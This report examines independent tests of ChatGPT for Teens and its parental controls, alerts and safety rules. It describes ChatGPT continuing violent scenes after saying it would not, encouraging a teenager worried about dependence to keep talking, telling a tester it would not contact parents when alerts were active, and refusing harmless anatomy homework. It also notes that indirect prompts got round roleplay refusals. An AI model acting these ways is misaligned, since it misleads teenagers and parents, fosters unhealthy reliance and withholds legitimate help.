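ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual roleplay in the Institute's tests, before and after the launch. It was less reliable when testers asked indirectly. For example, when they asked whether it was cheating on them, it answered as a partner. It also continued some violent scenes immediately after saying that it wouldn't, or that it would keep them non-graphic, although the new rules prohibit even non-graphic ones.

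The Institute used 168 prompts to test for friend-like language on accounts aged 13 and 17. Most answers were functionally identical before and after the launch, and some were almost word for word the same. ChatGPT said its favourite colour would probably be deep blue, and it agreed to talk all night, though it noted that sleep is important. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

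Not all of this is equally serious. The Institute also objected to phrases such as "I understand" and "that sounds upsetting", which are hard to avoid in a kind reply to someone in distress. The Model Spec mainly warns the assistant against starting personal exchanges, and a teenager who asks ChatGPT its favourite colour has already started one. But OpenAI's launch post promised more broadly that ChatGPT would not imply that it has feelings, and naming a favourite colour comes close to that.

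The reply about worried friends is the more important failure, because the teenager had raised the possibility that they were dependent on ChatGPT and it encouraged them to continue. The Institute found that ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described a risk from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the risk was their attachment to ChatGPT itself.

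### Why the comparison can't isolate teen mode

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's models as well as its teen settings that summer, which weakens the Institute's description of the launch as a natural experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol reached paying users on 6 August, while the Institute was running its "before" tests on paid accounts, so the earlier results may mix answers from two models. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol and Luna six days before the second round ended, though it is unclear whether either answered any of the test prompts.

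Some of the differences look more like effects of the new model than of teen mode. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a model tuned to give more direct answers without unnecessary detail. That could explain why the answers became shorter, and perhaps why the follow-up questions disappeared. OpenAI also introduced the extra under-18 training with this model, twelve days before it announced ChatGPT for Teens.

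The Institute acknowledges that it can't separate changes to the model from the effect of the teen settings. It also did not measure how often its scorers agreed, and it left out voice conversations, image generation and group chats. Its claim that some protections "got worse with the new Teen mode" is therefore stronger than the evidence allows. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, the Institute's parent organisation, was more cautious in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), describing the new version as not "acting that differently" from the old one.

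Not knowing what produced the later answers matters less for the rating, since teenagers received them either way. ChatGPT missed the Institute's threshold for crisis referrals in both rounds. But the results are already becoming outdated. MacRumors (2026) reported on 23 November that OpenAI was bringing GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary chats.

### OpenAI's objections

In *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed independent evaluation but did not believe the tests reflected how its safeguards work in practice. OpenAI also said that age prediction can take up to two weeks, twice as long as the Institute's test of adult-registered accounts lasted, and that users get some added protection in the meantime.

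According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI also argued that much of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active. The timing is relevant to the alerts to parents, but it does little to explain replies that left out hotlines or sounded like a friend, because the rules for answering teenagers apply whether or not a parent has linked an account.

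The Institute had sent OpenAI a draft for factual review and made the corrections it thought were warranted, but stood by its conclusions. Its head, Tom Siegel, told Axios that the August launch could still lead the industry, but that it felt like a marketing announcement without the engineering to support it. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Siegel recommended that teenagers not use the product for now.

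The Institute takes money from philanthropy and from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial independence. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. The lowest possible rating is hard to reconcile with leniency toward a funder, but Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter rules on children's use of AI, and alarming results help that campaign.

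### Why the two sets of results can both be right

OpenAI's scores and the Institute's results measure different things, so they conflict less than the headlines suggest. If a 14-year-old describes weeks of low mood, and ChatGPT answers kindly, gives no harmful information and suggests talking to a parent, OpenAI's test would probably count the answer as safe because it contains nothing forbidden. The Institute would count the same answer as a miss if the psychiatrists had decided that the prompt called for a crisis resource. A high self-harm score at OpenAI is therefore compatible with the Institute's finding that ChatGPT seldom facilitates harm but often fails to direct teenagers to help.

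The same applies to friendship. OpenAI's emotional-reliance test checks whether answers break the company's policies on unhealthy attachment, so a remark about a favourite colour would probably pass. The Institute counts such remarks because it is concerned with their combined effect on a teenager who talks to ChatGPT every day.

The two accounts do seem to conflict on hotlines. OpenAI told Axios that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources displayed to under-18 users during the period of the study, while the Institute counted fewer. Both could be true if more teenagers used ChatGPT when school resumed, which would raise the total even if each crisis conversation became less likely to include a hotline. OpenAI may also be counting helplines that appear on the screen outside the model's answer. It could settle the question by publishing the share of teenagers' crisis conversations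 in which a hotline appeared, before and after the launch.

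## What parents can control, and when they are alerted

Parents have no control over a teenager's ChatGPT account until it is linked to their own. Linking gives parents a page of settings and lets OpenAI send them safety notifications. OpenAI introduced both in September 2025, less than six weeks before it published the Blueprint.

### Linking the accounts

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent can send an invitation to link accounts, using the teenager's phone number or email address, or the teenager can send one to the parent. Nothing changes until the other person accepts. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time.

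Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive safety notifications. OpenAI also ends the link when it identifies the user as 18 or older, so mistaking a teenager for an adult can stop the alerts too.

While the accounts are linked, the teenager can see these settings but can't change them:

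| Setting | What the parent decides | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet Hours | When the teenager can't use ChatGPT | None scheduled |
| Study Hours | When new chats start in Study mode | None scheduled |
| Study mode | Whether new chats start in Study mode at any hour | Off |
| Memory | Whether ChatGPT uses saved memories in its answers | On where available |
| Voice | Whether the teenager can use voice conversations | On |
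| Image generation | Whether the teenager can create and edit images | On |
| Model training | Whether OpenAI can use the chats to improve its models | On |
| Health | Whether the teenager can connect health data | On where available |
| Reduce sensitive content | Whether the extra content filter applies | On |

Two more settings limit internet access for ChatGPT Work, which can run code and browse websites. None of the settings lets a parent read the teenager's chats, see the chat history or follow activity live.

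If a parent links the accounts and changes no settings, voice, images and memory stay on, and OpenAI can still train its models on the chats. The parent mainly gains the alerts. A parent can loosen the protections by turning off the sensitive-content filter, but the other under-18 rules stay in place.

Teenagers with no linked parent still get ChatGPT for Teens, including the filter and the stricter rules for answers, if OpenAI knows or estimates that they are under 18. They can schedule their own Study Hours and Quiet Hours, but no adult receives alerts about these teenagers.

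### How many families link

OpenAI doesn't say in its July and August 2026 posts on teenagers how many families have linked accounts. Torney and Radesky listed that number among their open questions in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* when the product launched. They also warned that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them.

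The nearest figure for how many parents use ChatGPT's controls comes from a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit that works on children's safety online. Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls* reports that almost half of the parents surveyed weren't using the controls already available across various digital media. Use of ChatGPT's controls could be lower, since linking accounts also needs the teenager's agreement.

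This number matters as much as the quality of the alerts. If one teenage user in five had a linked account, and those teenagers were as likely as the rest to be in crisis, even a flawless alert system would miss four crises out of five. The child-protection group CHILD USA has asked whether opt-in controls like these reduce the risks to children or only create an appearance of diligence. Outsiders can't answer that question without knowing how many families use the controls.

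The controls also apply only to the linked account. When they were new, Consumer Reports pointed out that teenagers can use ChatGPT without logging in or open another account. Stephen Balkam, FOSI's founder, told the magazine that OpenAI was "retrofitting" its product in response to public pressure.

### From a conversation to an alert

According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), automated systems look for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If they find any, a small team of specially trained people reviews the case. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI expects some false alarms but considers them better than failing to alert a parent.

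Human review should prevent some false alarms, but it takes time. An OpenAI representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said the company had committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once parent and teen accounts are linked. The statement does not specify whether the hour starts with the teenager's message, the automated detection or the reviewers' decision.

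In July 2026, OpenAI also began alerting parents when it closes a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts. These alerts are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger, according to an update to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish page for the original announcement. OpenAI is also introducing alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over a serious concern about violence.

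OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August as part of ChatGPT for Teens, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that they did not start until 10 September. For more than three weeks, parents who had read the announcement could have wrongly assumed that no alert meant OpenAI had found no sign of an eating disorder. As with self-harm, trained reviewers assess these cases before OpenAI sends an alert. The alerts cover ordinary chats but not ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

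The alert states the type of concern and may include support resources or mention action against the account. It contains no part of the conversation. The two alerts that the Institute's testers received after the launch also omitted the time of the conversation.

OpenAI has changed its position on calling the police, and the details remain unclear. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company might refer imminent threats against other people to the police but did not refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Altman reversed this for teenagers the following month, promising to contact the authorities as a last resort. When the parental controls launched two weeks later, the company was still working out how and when it would do this. Its current help page tells parents to call emergency services themselves and doesn't explain when OpenAI would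 do so.

### The first outside tests

FOSI tested the controls in November 2025 with a simulated teen account. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, Zhu found weaknesses in how ChatGPT established age, delays before the controls took effect, exposure to risky content, and purchases inside chats. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes FOSI's conclusion that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass" and inconsistent.

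These results are mainly of historical interest, because FOSI ran the test nine months before ChatGPT for Teens existed. One of the problems may remain, though. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, some settings changes still apply only to new conversations. OpenAI joined FOSI as a member in 2026, after the test, a connection relevant to anything FOSI publishes about the company from now on.

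Common Sense Media found in 2025 that alerts to parents about suicide and self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026), Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin had testers chat through a child account and watched the linked parent's inbox. Conversations about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes produced alerts, most often for physical harm. Conversations about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations produced none.

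OpenAI had never promised alerts about fraud or malware, so their absence reflects the intended scope of the alerts rather than a malfunction. The intermittent alerts about physical harm are more worrying. The researchers also saw ChatGPT refuse harmless questions, such as anatomy homework, without notifying the parent. They generated their starting prompts with another AI model, Claude, so real children might have worded their questions differently and got different results.

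### New accounts and no alerts

In 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute tested how much a teenager has to disclose before ChatGPT alerts a parent. Its testers created more than a dozen free accounts and linked each one to a parent's account before starting any conversation. They left every setting on its default.

The testers played four invented teenagers:

- Amara, 14, is suicidal after a break-up and lives with an abusive father.
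- Priya, 13, has a history of self-harm and asks for help to hurt herself more seriously.
- Vivian, 17, has been in residential treatment for an eating disorder and is restricting her food again.
- Elise, 16, has been purging for a year and hides it from her family.

Each character's sessions ranged from under 5 minutes to 45 minutes, and two characters also had hour-long sessions. The disclosures were explicit from the first few exchanges. The testers received no alerts, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

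Alerts did arrive when the Institute ran the longer series of prompts to compare ChatGPT before and after the August launch. It ran each series on one account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | Both within the hour |

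The later alerts were faster, but with two on each side this is only weak evidence of an improvement.

After the launch, the parent's account received one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, the two kinds of health crisis that OpenAI promises to report. Two alerts in 450 prompts doesn't mean 448 failures, because the prompts covered many conditions, including some, such as psychosis, for which OpenAI doesn't promise alerts. A system designed to send one alert per subject would also have sent two. The Institute's stronger complaint is that conversations on both subjects continued and the parent received no further alerts.

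### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. Its representative told Tech Times UK that the company uses this time to check the parent's identity and that linking is often much faster. The representative also said the delay happens only once, not before every alert, and argued that without the checks OpenAI might connect a teenager to the wrong parent or to a "bad actor".

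The waiting period is a reasonable precaution, and it would make little difference to most families, who link their accounts once and may keep them linked for years. It could also explain much of the Institute's result, since a tester who links two accounts and immediately starts a 15-minute conversation would get no alert however well the system worked. But OpenAI mentioned the waiting period on its help page only after reviewing the Institute's draft. Until then, a parent who linked accounts because of a crisis that evening had no way of knowing that the alerts might not work yet.

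The Institute rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its findings. OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover any explicit conversations that testers held on accounts already linked for more than three hours. The Institute didn't report how many accounts had been linked that long, or whether they had reached three hours before the conversation began. The number matters because one such account would show only that the system can miss an explicit disclosure, while ten would suggest that it usually does on new accounts.

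The late start of the eating-disorder alerts probably doesn't explain every missing alert either. One of the Institute's screenshots is dated 17 September, a week after those alerts began. It comes from a free, linked account registered to a 16-year-old, which matches Elise.

### Whether alerts depend on an account's history

The Institute's new accounts produced no alerts, but two accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced four. The Institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a particular message is.

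That would fit the results, but the two groups of accounts differed in other ways. The new accounts were free, while those that produced alerts were on paid plans. The older accounts also had far more time to complete the linking process, and their testers had sent hundreds more prompts, which gave the system more chances to detect something. A system that caught a small share of serious messages at random, regardless of account history, could produce much the same pattern.

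The Institute also warns that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months for homework and games may be no better protected than a new user when they first disclose a crisis. This prediction follows from the inference, and researchers could test it by linking an account, using it for a month of ordinary schoolwork and then disclosing a crisis. OpenAI could settle this sooner by publishing what triggers an alert, as the Institute recommends.

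Faster alerts are possible. When the Institute tested AI mental-health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. ChatGPT may not be able to match those apps, which serve far fewer people and exist for this purpose, but an hour of explicit conversation with no alert falls far short of that standard.

### Study Hours and Quiet Hours

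The Institute's testers got round both schedules that parents can set. OpenAI told Fried that it had consulted education experts and teenagers and had deliberately let students leave Study mode during Study Hours. The help page describes Study Hours as controlling how new chats start, which is less than the name suggests. Even within Study mode, a pop-up offering "Show me the answer" appeared in 43 per cent of answers to homework requests on the 13-year-old's account.

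OpenAI describes Quiet Hours as blocking access to ChatGPT. The block worked until testers used a simple workaround. A determined teenager could probably find it, so parents may not always be able to rely on Quiet Hours to keep ChatGPT off at night.

### How much a parent should know

Altman ranked teenagers' safety above their privacy, but the parental controls still protect much of that privacy. The case for telling parents more is clearest for alerts, because a parent who learns only that a child has discussed self-harm doesn't know whether it happened ten minutes or three days ago. The Institute wants alerts to include the time and more detail about the conversation. Ersoz and colleagues suggest giving parents short summaries of warnings and refusals without showing them the chats. The ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed in January 2026 would have gone further by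 requiring controls that let parents "monitor" their children's use of AI.

Giving parents the full chats would harm teenagers' safety as well as their privacy, since teenagers who expect a parent to read their questions may stop asking them. The Institute found ChatGPT's advice on puberty, family conflict and coming out generally appropriate for their age, and some teenagers will have nobody at home to ask about these subjects. Adding a time to an alert would reveal far less and would help the parent decide what to do.

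Teenagers also need to know what their parents might learn. On one linked account with notifications turned on, ChatGPT told the tester that it wouldn't contact parents. A teenager who believed this could disclose something and then feel betrayed when their parents received an alert. ChatGPT could instead explain that a parent may receive an alert but won't see the conversation.

The hardest case is a teenager in danger from a parent. The character Amara had an abusive father, and the testers warned in one message that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The Institute counted the lack of an alert in her sessions as a failure, as it did for the other three characters. But alerting such a father might put a real girl in more danger, and she would still need help from someone else.

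Human reviewers could in principle recognise such a case and hold back the alert. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page whether they do, or whom they would contact instead. Teenagers have some protection because both sides must agree to link accounts. They can refuse to link with an abusive parent or choose a safer one, though a controlling parent may leave them little choice. Adults have a better option, a separate feature called Trusted Contact, which lets them name one person for OpenAI to notify if it detects a serious risk of suicide. A version for teenagers, with a relative or school counsellor as the contact, would let OpenAI alert an adult without alerting the parent.
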